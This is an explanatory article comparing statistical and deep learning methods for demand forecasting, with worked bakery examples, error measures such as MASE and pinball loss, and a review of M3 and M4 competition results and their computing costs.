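# Deep learning and statistical methods in demand forecasting: what large comparisons show, and when better forecasts improve decisions

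## The forecasting methods compared and how their errors are measured

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product or service customers will want in a future period. Shops use the estimates to decide what to order, factories to decide what to make, and utilities to decide how much to supply. The older methods are statistical. Exponential smoothing, for example, dates from at least the 1950s and describes a series of past sales with a few numbers. The newer methods come from machine learning. They include gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, which fit far more flexible functions, usually to many series at once. Deep learning means neural networks with many layers.

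Forecasters disagree about how much the newer methods add. *Neural forecasting*, a 2020 overview by Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues at Amazon, called neural networks the state of the art for many practical forecasting tasks. The textbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is more cautious. It says that whether the newer methods are more accurate depends on the series, and that they require more computing and expertise and don't automatically improve business results.

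### One loaf in one shop

Suppose a shop sells rye bread six days a week, on average 31 loaves on a weekday and 49 on a Saturday, so 204 a week. The manager has two years of daily sales and has to tell the bakery how many loaves to deliver. If the bakery wants two days' notice, the forecast has to reach two days ahead; that distance is its horizon. (Sales are only a stand-in for demand. On a day when the bread ran out at noon, the till recorded 31 loaves and nobody counted the customers who left without one.)

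The simplest usable method is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. If a shop sold 52 loaves last Saturday, the forecast for next Saturday is 52. The method needs no fitting and captures the weekly pattern, but it also repeats anything unusual about last Saturday. Where sales have both a weekly and a yearly pattern, the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* recommends copying whichever is stronger, or averaging the two. A comparison without a simple baseline is of little use, because forecasts can fail to beat one. The same chapter cites a 2014 study by Morlidge of several businesses, in which half of the forecasts did no better than the plain naive forecast, which repeats the latest observation.

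### Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of sales and corrects it by a fraction of each new error. With $y_t$ for sales in week $t$ and $\ell_t$ for the level after that week,

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1}),$$

and the forecast for the next week is $\ell_t$. The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Take weekly totals, so that the Saturday peak drops out, and set $\alpha = 0.2$. The level stands at 200 and the shop sells 230 loaves. The error is 30, a fifth of it is 6, and the new forecast is 206. The following week the shop sells 196. The error is now −10, and the forecast falls to 204.

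That 204 is a weighted average: 0.2 × 196 + 0.16 × 230 + 0.64 × 200. Each week counts 0.8 times as much as the week after it, and this exponential decay gives the method its name. At $\alpha = 1$ the method becomes the naive forecast, and at $\alpha = 0$ the forecast never changes. Software picks the value of $\alpha$ that would have forecast the past best. According to *Exponential smoothing*, another chapter of the same online textbook, values up to about 0.2 typically work well for demand, because demand usually has a fairly stable underlying level.

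The forecasts for two and ten weeks ahead are also 204, because no new information has arrived in between. Forecasters add trend and seasonal components when they need something other than a flat line. Each component has its own update and smoothing parameter, and the trend is often damped so that it flattens out over long horizons. Combining the possible forms of error, trend and season gives thirty models, known together as ETS.

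ARIMA approaches the series as a regression on its own past. The autoregressive part predicts this week's demand from previous weeks' demand, as in

$$y_t = a_0 + a_1 y_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the error. If the series has a trend, the forecaster first replaces sales by their changes from week to week (differencing) and adds the predicted change back on at the end. The moving-average part, which has nothing to do with averaging recent sales, uses past errors as further predictors. An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model has $p$ past values, $d$ rounds of differencing and $q$ past errors.

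The two families overlap. Take one round of differencing and one past error:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = e_t - (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}.$$

After the week with 230 loaves, the forecast is 230 − 0.8 × 30 = 206, the same as exponential smoothing gave. Simple exponential smoothing is therefore ARIMA(0,1,1). Although ARIMA is more general, the chapter *ARIMA models* reports that exponential smoothing has tended to forecast more accurately in large competitions. A wider choice of models also gives more ways to fit accidents of the past. This problem, called overfitting, is much larger with neural networks.

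The implementation of the Theta method that Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) used as a benchmark in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift, meaning that the forecast rises or falls by a fixed amount each period. In the standard version, the drift is half the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole history, which cautiously assumes that about half of the long-run trend will continue. If that line climbs by two loaves a week and the level is 204, the forecasts for the next three weeks are 205, 206 and 207. For seasonal data, software usually removes the seasonal pattern before forecasting and restores it afterwards.

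### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree does not account for the order of days, so the forecaster first turns the series into a table, as Nikpour describes in *From ARIMA to Transformers*. Each row is one day. The target column holds that day's sales, and the other columns hold information available beforehand, such as sales one day and one week earlier, average sales over the previous four weeks, the weekday, the month, the price and whether the bread is on promotion. Outside information such as price and promotion is called a covariate. The forecaster must know a covariate's value for the day being forecast, which is easy for the calendar and planned promotions but hard for the weather.

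A tree splits these rows by yes-or-no conditions and assigns each resulting group a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. For the rye bread, it could start from the overall mean of 34 loaves a day. Saturday sales are then 15 above the forecast and weekday sales 3 below. The first tree splits on "Saturday or not" and assigns the two groups 15 and −3, but the algorithm adds only a fraction of each number, say a tenth, so the forecasts move to 35.5 and 33.7. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, 13.5 and −2.7, and may split on Saturday again, or on promotions if they now explain more. After several hundred rounds, the sum can contain complex rules, such as that a price cut lifts Saturday sales only outside the holidays. LightGBM and XGBoost are fast implementations of this method.

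These trees predict a constant for each group, so their forecasts stay flat beyond the range of the training data. If a product's sales keep growing, the forecasts will be too low unless the forecaster removes the trend beforehand. To forecast several days ahead, the forecaster can either train a separate model for each horizon or run a one-day model repeatedly, using its own forecasts in place of lagged sales that have not yet been observed. Montero-Manso and Hyndman used the second approach for all their pooled models.

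### Recurrent networks and DeepAR

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A recurrent network applies the same small network at every time step and carries forward a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes the series so far.

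Early recurrent networks were hard to train because the training signal has to travel back through every time step, and over a long series it tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow far too large. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a cell whose contents change little from step to step, with gates that control what enters the cell and what it passes on. Benidis and colleagues explain that this leaves at least one path along which the signal persists.

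DeepAR, which Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, developed at Amazon, is a good example because it was built for retail demand. For the rye bread it works like this:

1. At each day the network takes in yesterday's sales, yesterday's hidden state and today's covariates, and computes a new hidden state.
2. From that state it computes the parameters of a probability distribution for today's sales. For counts the authors use the negative binomial distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu + a\mu^2$, where $a$ is a second number that the network supplies. With $\mu = 34$ and $a = 0.05$ the variance is about 92, so a typical deviation is nearly 10 loaves.
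3. During training the actual sales are available, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make those sales as probable as possible.
4. For a forecast, the program runs through the history, then draws a random number from tomorrow's distribution, feeds it back in as though it were tomorrow's sales, and continues to the end of the horizon. That is one possible future. Several hundred repetitions give a whole distribution.

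Since each draw is a complete path, the manager can add up the days within each one and find, for example, the total that demand from Thursday to Saturday will exceed only one time in ten. Separate forecasts for the three days wouldn't give that total.

Average weekly sales at Amazon differ by orders of magnitude between items, roughly following a power law, and a neural network performs poorly when its inputs vary this much in size. DeepAR therefore divides each item's sales by a scale factor, one plus the item's average sales, and multiplies the network's output by the same factor. With an average of 34 loaves, the factor is 35, so sales of 49 loaves enter the network as 1.4. Sales of 4,900 units of a product that sells a hundred times as much would enter as nearly the same value. Because big sellers are rare, uniform random sampling would seldom pick them for training, so the algorithm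 samples items in proportion to their scale factor. In its developers' own comparison, DeepAR improved accuracy by around 15% over the state-of-the-art methods of the time.

### Transformers

A transformer drops the step-by-step summary and compares all positions in the input with one another directly. From each position, say each past day, it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that day $i$ gives to day $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

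$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The new representation of day $i$ is the average of all the values, weighted by $w_{ij}$. This is attention. If training has found it useful, the days before Easter can draw heavily on the days before last Easter, with nothing lost on the way through three hundred intermediate steps. The comparison by itself ignores order, so the inputs have to include some code for position or date.

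Comparing all the values in a series with one another takes a lot of computation, because a year of 364 daily values makes 132,496 pairs. Some newer designs cut the series into short blocks, called patches, and compare those instead. Weekly patches reduce the same year to 2,704 pairs. Patching is also common in foundation models, which are large networks that developers pretrain on many series and then apply to new ones.

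A forecaster with several years of monthly data on one product can fit exponential smoothing or ARIMA and expect sensible forecasts. Any of these networks, being more flexible, may well give erratic forecasts when fitted to the same few dozen numbers, so practitioners hardly ever train one on a single series.

### Local and global models

A local model is fitted to one series, so the rye bread and the baguette each get their own $\alpha$. A global model is a single function trained on the pooled data of many series and then used to forecast each of them. Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta are normally local, while trees and networks are normally global.

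Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that a single function applied to all products can in principle reproduce any collection of local forecasts, so pooling may help even when the products don't resemble one another. The function takes a product's history as its input, so it can return different forecasts for rye bread and baguettes, whose histories differ. Two products with identical histories would get identical forecasts from a local method too. The proof requires the complete history, however. If the function receives only the last seven days of sales, two products that sold the same amounts that week get the same forecast, even if their sales were very different in the spring. Global models therefore need longer input histories than local ones.

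They can also afford them. The paper's second argument concerns the gap between the error on past data and the error on new data. For $K$ independent series with an effective length of $N$ observations each, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected new error exceeds the past error by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of functions the method could have chosen})}{2NK}}$$

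with high probability (a small term for the confidence level is missing here). For local models that number multiplies with each additional series, so its logarithm grows in step with $K$ and the extra data bring no relief. For a global model it stays put while the denominator grows.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 products with 100 effective observations each, and every parameter is a 64-bit number. If each product has its own local model with three parameters, the bound is 0.82, which is close to no guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. If one global model with 300 parameters covers all the products, the bound is 0.26. The global model has a hundred times as many parameters as any single local model, but only a tenth as many as all the local models combined.

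These are worst-case bounds, and a better bound doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The comparison also assumes that both approaches fit the past equally well. For a single series the argument reverses, because a local model from the same class can always fit that series at least as closely. The products in a real shop also aren't independent. Rain keeps customers away from the whole shop, so a thousand products provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. Still, the paper's experiments on benchmark data agreed with the theory. Linear regressions on past values, pooled across series, were competitive while using far fewer parameters than the simplest local methods.

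That last result affects how to interpret almost any comparison of deep learning with statistical methods. A network trained on thousands of series differs from an exponential smoothing model fitted to each series separately in both the type of function and the amount of data used to fit it. If the network is more accurate, the reason may be the pooling of data across series, and a linear model or tree-based model trained on the same pooled data might have done as well.

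Because a global model pools data across products, it can forecast sales of a loaf introduced last week from how new products have generally sold. Salinas and colleagues, for example, give DeepAR the age of each series as a covariate. But pooling also makes the forecast for rye bread depend on every other product in the training data, so adjusting the model to improve that forecast may worsen the one for croissants.

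### Measuring the error

Any test has to fit the model to data up to a chosen date, the forecast origin, and score it on what came after. The worked example in *Forecasting with fpp3* does this with a monthly beer series, using ten later months only for evaluation. Splitting the days at random, as is usual for other machine-learning problems, would let the model train on Friday and Sunday and then predict the Saturday in between. A global model can also pick up information about the test week if its training data include other products' sales from that week, since those sales already reflect events such as a heatwave. Using the weather that actually occurred as a covariate, instead of the weather forecast of the time, also gives the model information that was not available at the forecast origin. One test period can favour a method by luck, so careful studies repeat the test from several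 origins.

The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, are both measured in loaves, so their averages across products are misleading. As the textbook chapter *Error measures* points out, an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 and poor for one that sells 30. Percentage errors can be compared across products, but on a day without sales they require dividing by zero. The "symmetric" percentage error divides by the average of forecast and actual sales instead, but whenever actual sales are zero it equals 200%, whether the forecast was 1 or 1,000.

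Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the error of a naive forecast on the training data. This is the mean absolute scaled error:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average of } |y_t-\hat y_t| \text{ over the test periods}}{\text{average of } |y_t-y_{t-m}| \text{ over the training periods}}.$$

Here $y_t$ is actual sales, $\hat y_t$ the forecast and $m$ the length of the season; $m = 1$ gives the plain naive forecast. If using last week's sales as the forecast gave an average error of 8 loaves in the training period, and a model's average error in the test period is 6 loaves, the model's MASE is 0.75. The denominator is zero only if past sales never changed from one season to the next. For three of the paper's example series, MASE was the only measure compared that stayed usable.

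A model with a MASE above 1 can still be useful, because with $m = 1$ the measure divides by a one-step-ahead error, while the forecasts may reach a year ahead. MASE works best for comparing methods on the same data. For example, a working paper cited in *Exponential smoothing* found that, on more than 50,000 competition series, choosing among eight well-behaved ETS models gave more accurate forecasts (a MASE of 0.942) than choosing among all thirty (1.046).

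The root mean squared scaled error does the same with squares:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } (y_t-\hat y_t)^2 \text{ over the test periods}}{\text{average of } (y_t-y_{t-m})^2 \text{ over the training periods}}}.$$

Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. A model that is off by 6 loaves on each of four days has the same MAE as one that is off by 2, 2, 2 and 18, but the first has an RMSE of 6 and the second 9.2. Forecasting the median of demand minimizes the expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The median and mean can be far apart when most days have no sales.

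Neither score is any use for judging a statement like "45 loaves will be enough on nine Saturdays in ten". That is a quantile forecast, and its score is the pinball loss. For the quantile level $\tau$ and the forecast $q$,

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and $q = 45$, the pinball loss is 4.5 if demand is 50 and 0.5 if demand is 40. This asymmetry means that the true quantile gives the lowest expected loss. Raising $q$ by one loaf adds 0.1 to the loss when demand is below it and subtracts 0.9 when demand is above it, and these effects balance when demand stays below $q$ nine times in ten. At $\tau = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error. Trees and networks can minimise pinball loss directly in training. A shop that loses more money on a missing loaf than on a stale one has a similar cost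 function.

### Why noise shrinks the gain from a better model

Some of the variation in demand is beyond any method. Whether the family next door has guests on Thursday isn't in the data. Write demand as $y = f + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the best possible forecast from the available information and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A model produces $\hat f$ in place of $f$. Its expected squared error is

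$$E(y-\hat f)^2 = E(f-\hat f)^2 + 2E[(f-\hat f)\,\varepsilon] + \sigma^2.$$

The middle term is zero because $f$ and $\hat f$ both depend only on information that, by definition, does not affect the average of $\varepsilon$. This leaves the irreducible variance plus the model's excess error, which is the only part that can improve.

Now let a better model halve the excess error, from 20 to 10. How large that looks depends on the noise:

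| Irreducible variance | RMSE, old model | RMSE, better model | Fall | Fall with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.87 | 22.5% | 55.3% |
| 20 | 6.32 | 5.48 | 13.4% | 29.3% |
| 100 | 10.95 | 10.49 | 4.3% | 8.7% |

The modelling achievement is the same in every row. On the noisy product, even a perfect model would lower the RMSE by less than 9%, so a 4% gain is about half of the possible improvement. Chance variation in a single test period can hide a difference that small.

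Scaling the error doesn't change this, because MASE and RMSSE divide both models' errors by the same number. But it does give a useful reference point. If sales scatter independently around a constant level with variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible forecast has error variance $\sigma^2$. The naive forecast has error variance $2\sigma^2$, because its error is the difference between two independent noise terms. The best possible RMSSE is therefore about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, so a model that scores 0.72 on such a series has almost no room to improve.

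How much forecast error is irreducible depends on the information available. If the manager's records don't show promotions, the jumps in demand they cause are noise to every method. Once someone adds a promotion column, a method that uses covariates can learn the pattern. Adding relevant data can therefore reduce errors that a better model alone can't. F4SG's *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of workshop slides, recommends a simple baseline such as the historical average when a series is too noisy, short or irregular to model reliably.

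### Why totals are easier to forecast

Noise partly cancels when products are added together. Suppose the shop carries 100 products that each sell 34 units a day, with independent noise of standard deviation 10. For one product, the noise is 29% of sales. Because the noise is independent, the variances add, so total sales of 3,400 have a variance of 100 × 10² = 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100, which is 2.9% of sales. In general, the relative noise falls with the square root of the number of products.

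This result depends heavily on the products' noise being independent. If the noise of any two products has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is 330 and the relative noise is 9.7%. Adding more products hardly lowers the relative noise, because shared shocks such as weather and local events don't average out.

A model's own errors also fail to cancel out in a total when they go the same way for every product. Suppose again that the noise is independent, and that a model misses the start of the summer season and forecasts 2 units too few for each of 100 products. For a single product, this adds 4 to a noise variance of 100, and correcting it would lower the RMSE by 1.9%. For the total, the forecast is 200 units too low against noise with a standard deviation of 100, and the correction would lower the RMSE from 224 to 100, or by 55%. The same correction therefore barely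 improves the forecasts a manager needs to order each product, but greatly improves the forecast for the whole shop. This fits the pattern that *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* reports from the M5 competition on retail sales, where machine learning had a much greater advantage on aggregated series than on single products in single stores.

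## M3 and M4: business and economic series

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised public competitions since 1982. In most of these M competitions, entrants receive the histories of many series and forecast the most recent values, which the organisers hold back for scoring. After the first competition, which used 1,001 series, the organisers concluded that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. M3 and M4 repeated the test with more series.

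M3, whose results appeared in 2000, has 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. M4 followed in 2018 with 100,000 series, of which 95,000 are yearly, quarterly or monthly. Many are short. The minimum length in M3 was 48 observations for monthly series and 14 for yearly ones, and the minimums in M4 were similar.

Most of the M3 and M4 series cover industry, finance, population or national economies rather than demand. The microeconomic series, which are the closest to one company's sales, make up about a quarter of each collection. Entrants had no data on prices or promotions, and in M4 they had no dates either. The competitions therefore tested how well a method could forecast from a short history alone, in M3 up to 18 months, eight quarters or six years ahead. Researchers still use M3 for inventory simulations, and a 2026 test of the pretrained model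 TimesFM-3 used M4, but the main accuracy results below date from 2000 to 2022 and are best read as historical.

### M3 and the case for simple methods

The usual error measure in this literature is sMAPE, the symmetric absolute percentage error averaged over all forecasts. The usual baseline is Naive 2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and restores the pattern. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, recalculated the M3 scores. Naive 2 had an sMAPE of 15.46%, an automatic ARIMA procedure 13.99%, and a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing 13.51%. Theta did best of these original entries, at 13.05%.

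Theta is close to the simplest method on that list, since it amounts to simple exponential smoothing with drift. ARIMA is more general than any of the three smoothing methods but finished behind their average. Forecasters therefore cited M3 to support the view that simple methods match complex ones.

M3 hardly tested neural networks, though. The organisers approached researchers in the field, but only one took part, and their forecasts did poorly. Computing was expensive, and 3,003 series were a lot to process at the time.

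### The 2018 comparison on monthly series

In March 2018 Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos published the missing comparison of ten machine-learning methods, including an LSTM, with eight statistical ones. They used the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 observations for training and held back the last 18 months of each.

The machine-learning methods were generally less accurate than the statistical ones. For forecasts one month ahead, the best of them, a Bayesian neural network, was less accurate than every statistical method except Naive 2. Over the full 18 months, its sMAPE was 12.09%, compared with 11.98% for ARIMA and 11.17% for ETS. The ranking by MASE was the same, with 0.93 for the network, 0.91 for ARIMA and 0.90 for ETS.

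The researchers trained each machine-learning model on one series at a time, so each network had perhaps a hundred observations to learn from. Flexible models should do worst in this setting. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) made this objection and supported it with a learning curve, which compared the methods as the training sample grew. The machine-learning methods became relatively more accurate with larger samples, and the paper concluded that the 2018 result holds only for extremely small samples.

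Makridakis and colleagues later defended the choice of methods in their 2018 study by explaining that they had run it in early 2017, when no mature public software for deep forecasting models existed. Because of that choice, the study provides little evidence about networks trained on many series together.

### M4: a hybrid wins and the pure machine-learning entries fail

M4 ran from January to May 2018. Its main benchmark, Comb, was the same average of three smoothing methods that had scored 13.51% in M3. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a method that combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network. Its sMAPE was close to 10% lower than Comb's, whereas Theta had beaten that average by a little over 3% in M3. Smyl's method also produced the most accurate 95% prediction intervals.

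None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat Comb, and only one beat Naive 2. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries combined mostly statistical methods. The runner-up, from Montero-Manso and colleagues, averaged forecasts from seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method. A machine-learning algorithm set the weights for each series using features of its history.

The organisers interpreted this as a defeat for machine learning used on its own. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) disputed the division between "machine learning" and "statistical" methods that this interpretation depends on. The top two entries fit that division badly, because both used exponential smoothing or related methods and also learned from many series at once.

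### How Smyl's hybrid works

Smyl had earlier tried networks without the smoothing. In conference slides, Smyl (2017) reported that the best ensemble of networks reached an sMAPE of 13.99% on the monthly M3 series. The networks were more complex but roughly tied with Theta, at 13.89%, and the plain average of ARIMA and ETS, at 13.91%.

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, puts this down to the seasonal adjustment. A standard procedure had removed the seasonal pattern before training began, so the forecast errors could not correct it, and such procedures tend to be least reliable at the end of a series, where a forecast starts. The M4 entry moved the adjustment inside the model. For a monthly series it works as follows:

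1. Every series gets its own exponential smoothing, with a level $\ell_t$ and seasonal factors $s_t$:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t.$$

A factor of 1.2 means the month's value is normally 20% above the level. The equations contain no trend, because the network will supply it.

2. The program slides two windows along the series. The input window covers at least one full season and the output window covers the 18 months after it. The program divides the values in both by the last level in the input window and by their seasonal factors, and takes logarithms.

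3. A recurrent network, with weights shared across many series, reads the inputs and returns 18 numbers. They describe where the series is heading relative to its current level.

4. The program reverses step 2. If the network's output for $h$ months ahead is $z_h$, the forecast is $\hat y_{t+h} = e^{z_h}\,\ell_t\,s_{t+h}$.

5. Training compares the forecasts with the actual values and adjusts everything together: the shared network weights, and also each series' own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and starting seasonal factors. The next pass through the data begins with new levels and factors.

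Suppose a bakery's level is 5,000 loaves a month and its December factor is 1.2. A December with sales of 6,300 enters the network as $\log(6{,}300/6{,}000)$, or about 0.05. If the network returns 0.03 for the following December and the factor is still 1.2, the forecast is $e^{0.03} \times 5{,}000 \times 1.2$, about 6,180 loaves. Dividing by the level puts series on a common scale, as DeepAR's scale factor does, and dividing by the seasonal factors also removes differences in when sales peak. The network can therefore use the pooled data to learn how trends usually continue, including nonlinear trends.

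The network is a modified LSTM. In the monthly version, its four layers take their memory from 1, 3, 6 and 12 steps back, which helps it retain older information. Ordinary LSTMs did slightly worse in Smyl's tests, and Smyl expected networks without recurrence to do worse still.

Two adjustments to the training objective had a surprisingly large effect. The first was a penalty on abrupt changes in the level's growth rate. This kept the level smooth, so the network concentrated on the trend instead of fitting leftover seasonal variation, as it tended to do when the level was jagged. Smyl thinks it conceivable that the entry would not have won without this penalty. The second was a pinball loss with a quantile level typically between 0.45 and 0.49. Aiming slightly below the median corrected a small upward bias caused by working in logarithms.

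For the submission, Smyl also averaged forecasts across six to nine independent training runs and, within each run, across the last four or five passes through the data. For the yearly, weekly, daily and hourly series, each run trained several networks side by side and repeatedly reassigned each series to the networks that had forecast it best. This "ensemble of specialists" had improved accuracy on the M3 monthly data by around 3%, though Smyl warns that the gain was unstable.

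The hybrid's daily and weekly forecasts were weaker than its monthly, quarterly and yearly ones. Daily and weekly series made up less than 5% of M4, so they barely affected the ranking, but shops order stock daily or weekly. After the competition, Smyl set the learning rate for the smoothing parameters to three times that of the rest of the model, which brought the daily and weekly results up to the level of the best benchmarks.

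### N-BEATS: the same score without the smoothing

In 2019 Oreshkin, Carpov, Chapados and Bengio published N-BEATS, a neural network that beat Smyl's M4 score without using exponential smoothing or recurrence. It consists of a chain of blocks, each a small stack of ordinary network layers. The first block reads the recent history and produces a contribution to the forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the history it has accounted for. The network subtracts the reconstruction from the history and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' contributions. The method resembles boosting, except that all the blocks train together.

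In one version, the blocks can produce any shape. In another, some blocks can produce only smooth trends and others only repeating seasonal curves, so a forecaster can look at the two parts separately. This restriction did not reduce accuracy on M3, where Makridakis and colleagues list errors of 12.47% for the free version, 12.43% for the restricted one and 12.37% for a combination of both. Theta's error was 13.05%.

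N-BEATS removed the main reason for thinking that a neural network needs a statistical model attached. However, its developers had an easier task than the M4 entrants because they worked after the competition had ended, when the held-back values were already public. The published scores are also for ensembles of many networks, and the individual networks were relatively inaccurate.

### The 2022 comparison: 200 networks against ARIMA and ETS

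In their 2022 paper, Makridakis and colleagues returned to M3 to test four deep learning models using GluonTS, a software toolkit from Amazon, which also supported the study through a research award. The models were DeepAR, a transformer, a plain feed-forward network, and WaveNet, which DeepMind originally built to generate audio. Unlike the networks in the 2018 study, all four were global models.

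A network's forecasts depend on the random numbers used to start training, so the researchers trained each design 50 times and took the median forecast. The deep ensemble's forecast was the median across all 200 networks. The researchers compared it mainly with the median of two forecasts, one from ARIMA and one from ETS.

On the 1,045 monthly series of the 2018 study, none of the four designs beat ETS on sMAPE, even after averaging over 50 copies. DeepAR came closest, with 11.25% against 11.17%. Only the full deep ensemble came out ahead of the statistical pair, and its lead depended on the horizon:

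| Months ahead | ARIMA and ETS, sMAPE | 200 networks, sMAPE | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.91% | 8.55% | +8.1% |
| 1 to 6 | 8.93% | 8.83% | −1.1% |
| 7 to 12 | 10.31% | 9.90% | −4.0% |
| 13 to 18 | 13.66% | 12.50% | −8.5% |
| All 18 | 10.97% | 10.41% | −5.1% |

The networks' overall lead was smaller when measured by MASE, at 2.3%, and the statistical pair was slightly better over the first six months. A company that reorders every month would have gained nothing from using the networks on these series, but a company planning capacity for the year after next might have benefited.

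Makridakis and colleagues suggest that the networks do relatively better at longer horizons because they are trained to minimise error over the whole horizon, whereas software normally fits ARIMA and ETS to minimise the one-step error. To check, they fitted Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend, to the same series twice, once to minimise the one-month error and once to minimise the average error over 18 months. The first version was better at short horizons and the second at long ones. Changing the fitting criterion may therefore give exponential smoothing some of the same long-range advantage.

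The explanation is probably incomplete. It fits the feed-forward network, which outputs all 18 months at once and had a high first-month error of 10.35%. It also fits DeepAR, which learns to predict one step at a time from actual past values and had a first-month error of 8.05%, close to ARIMA's 8.02%. But it doesn't explain why WaveNet, which also works one step at a time, had a first-month error of 10.06%.

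The second part of the study covered all 3,003 series. Here the deep ensemble tied with the statistical pair one period ahead and led by 8.6% at horizons of 13 to 18 periods. These are the overall scores, with some other methods for comparison:

| Method | sMAPE, all M3 series |
|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 15.46% |
| ARIMA | 13.94% |
| ETS | 13.34% |
| Theta | 13.05% |
| Median of ARIMA and ETS | 13.04% |
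| EXP (a statistical method related to Theta) | 12.71% |
| DeepAR, 50 networks | 12.71% |
| N-BEATS, both versions combined | 12.37% |
| Deep ensemble, 200 networks | 12.27% |

The deep ensemble's overall lead over the statistical pair was 5.9%. The lead was largest on yearly and quarterly series (7.3% and 7.5%), smaller on monthly ones (5.5%) and only 1.1% on the remaining 174. The researchers link this pattern to trend and seasonality. They regressed each ensemble's errors on features of the series and found that the networks handled noise and trend somewhat better, while the statistical pair handled seasonal patterns somewhat better, though the differences between the coefficients were small. Repeating the comparison from two forecast origins gave similar scores, so the overall lead is unlikely to be due to luck with one test period.

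Every pair of deep designs also beat the statistical pair, by 0.4% to 6.1%, and DeepAR with the feed-forward network did as well as all four designs together, so the lead apparently does not arise just because four designs were compared with two methods. Each deep pair still contained 100 trained networks, however.

The other possible explanation for the networks' lead is pooling, since they learned across series and ARIMA and ETS did not. To check this, the study included a pooled linear regression, but its error was 16.99%, worse than Naive 2's. This is surprising, because the pooled regressions of Montero-Manso and Hyndman were competitive. One possible reason is that the regression used only as many past values as it had to forecast, 18 for a monthly series and 8 for a quarterly one, and global models need long input histories. The result shows that pooling alone doesn't make a model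 accurate, but not how much of the networks' lead a better pooled regression would have matched.

### What the accuracy cost

ARIMA and ETS together took 78 minutes to fit and forecast the 1,045 monthly series. The 200 networks took 20,680 minutes, or more than 14 days, and produced an error about 5% lower. The search for good settings took another 7,289 hours, or ten months on one machine.

A company could shorten the computation by using fewer networks and training them in parallel. About 75 networks gave nearly the same accuracy as 200, at roughly a third of the computing time. Faster hardware has surely helped since. Even so, a business that needs new forecasts every night for tens of thousands of products could not have used the ensemble as the researchers ran it, and they said its computing demands would probably rule it out for everyday forecasting with regular retraining.

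### The reply: cheap statistical ensembles

Some statistical methods were also more accurate than the two-method benchmark. EXP, which Spiliotis and others published in 2019, combines data smoothing, a variant of Theta and shrunken seasonal factors. It matched the 50 DeepAR networks on M3, and the deep ensemble's lead over it is 3.5%, compared with 5.9% over the benchmark. In M4, Petropoulos and Svetunkov came sixth, slightly behind the runner-up, with the median of forecasts from four fairly simple statistical methods.

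Nixtla, a company that develops open-source forecasting software, took up this argument. Its StatsForecast library compiles models such as ETS and an optimised version of Theta into fast machine code, so the 78 minutes in the 2022 study are themselves partly a matter of software. In a Reddit post about one of the company's tests, fedegarzar compared an ensemble of such models with Amazon Forecast, a commercial service, on the retail data of the later M5 competition. The score was a weighted RMSSE:

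| | Statistical ensemble | Amazon Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted RMSSE | 0.669 | 1.617 |
| Running time | 14.5 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| Cost | $1.20 | $803.53 |

The post concludes that classical methods beat machine learning in speed, accuracy and cost on these data. The cost figures are striking, but the accuracy result doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because Nixtla was testing its own software against a competitor's product, and a single commercial service doesn't represent machine learning in general. The service's error was 2.4 times as large as that of a few classical models, which suggests a problem with the service or its set-up. In M5 itself, machine-learning methods took the top places.

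On the M3 and M4 series, combining a few statistical methods gave forecasts within several percent of the best networks' accuracy, in a tiny fraction of the computing time. Whether the networks' extra accuracy justifies the extra computing depends on how much forecast errors cost the business.

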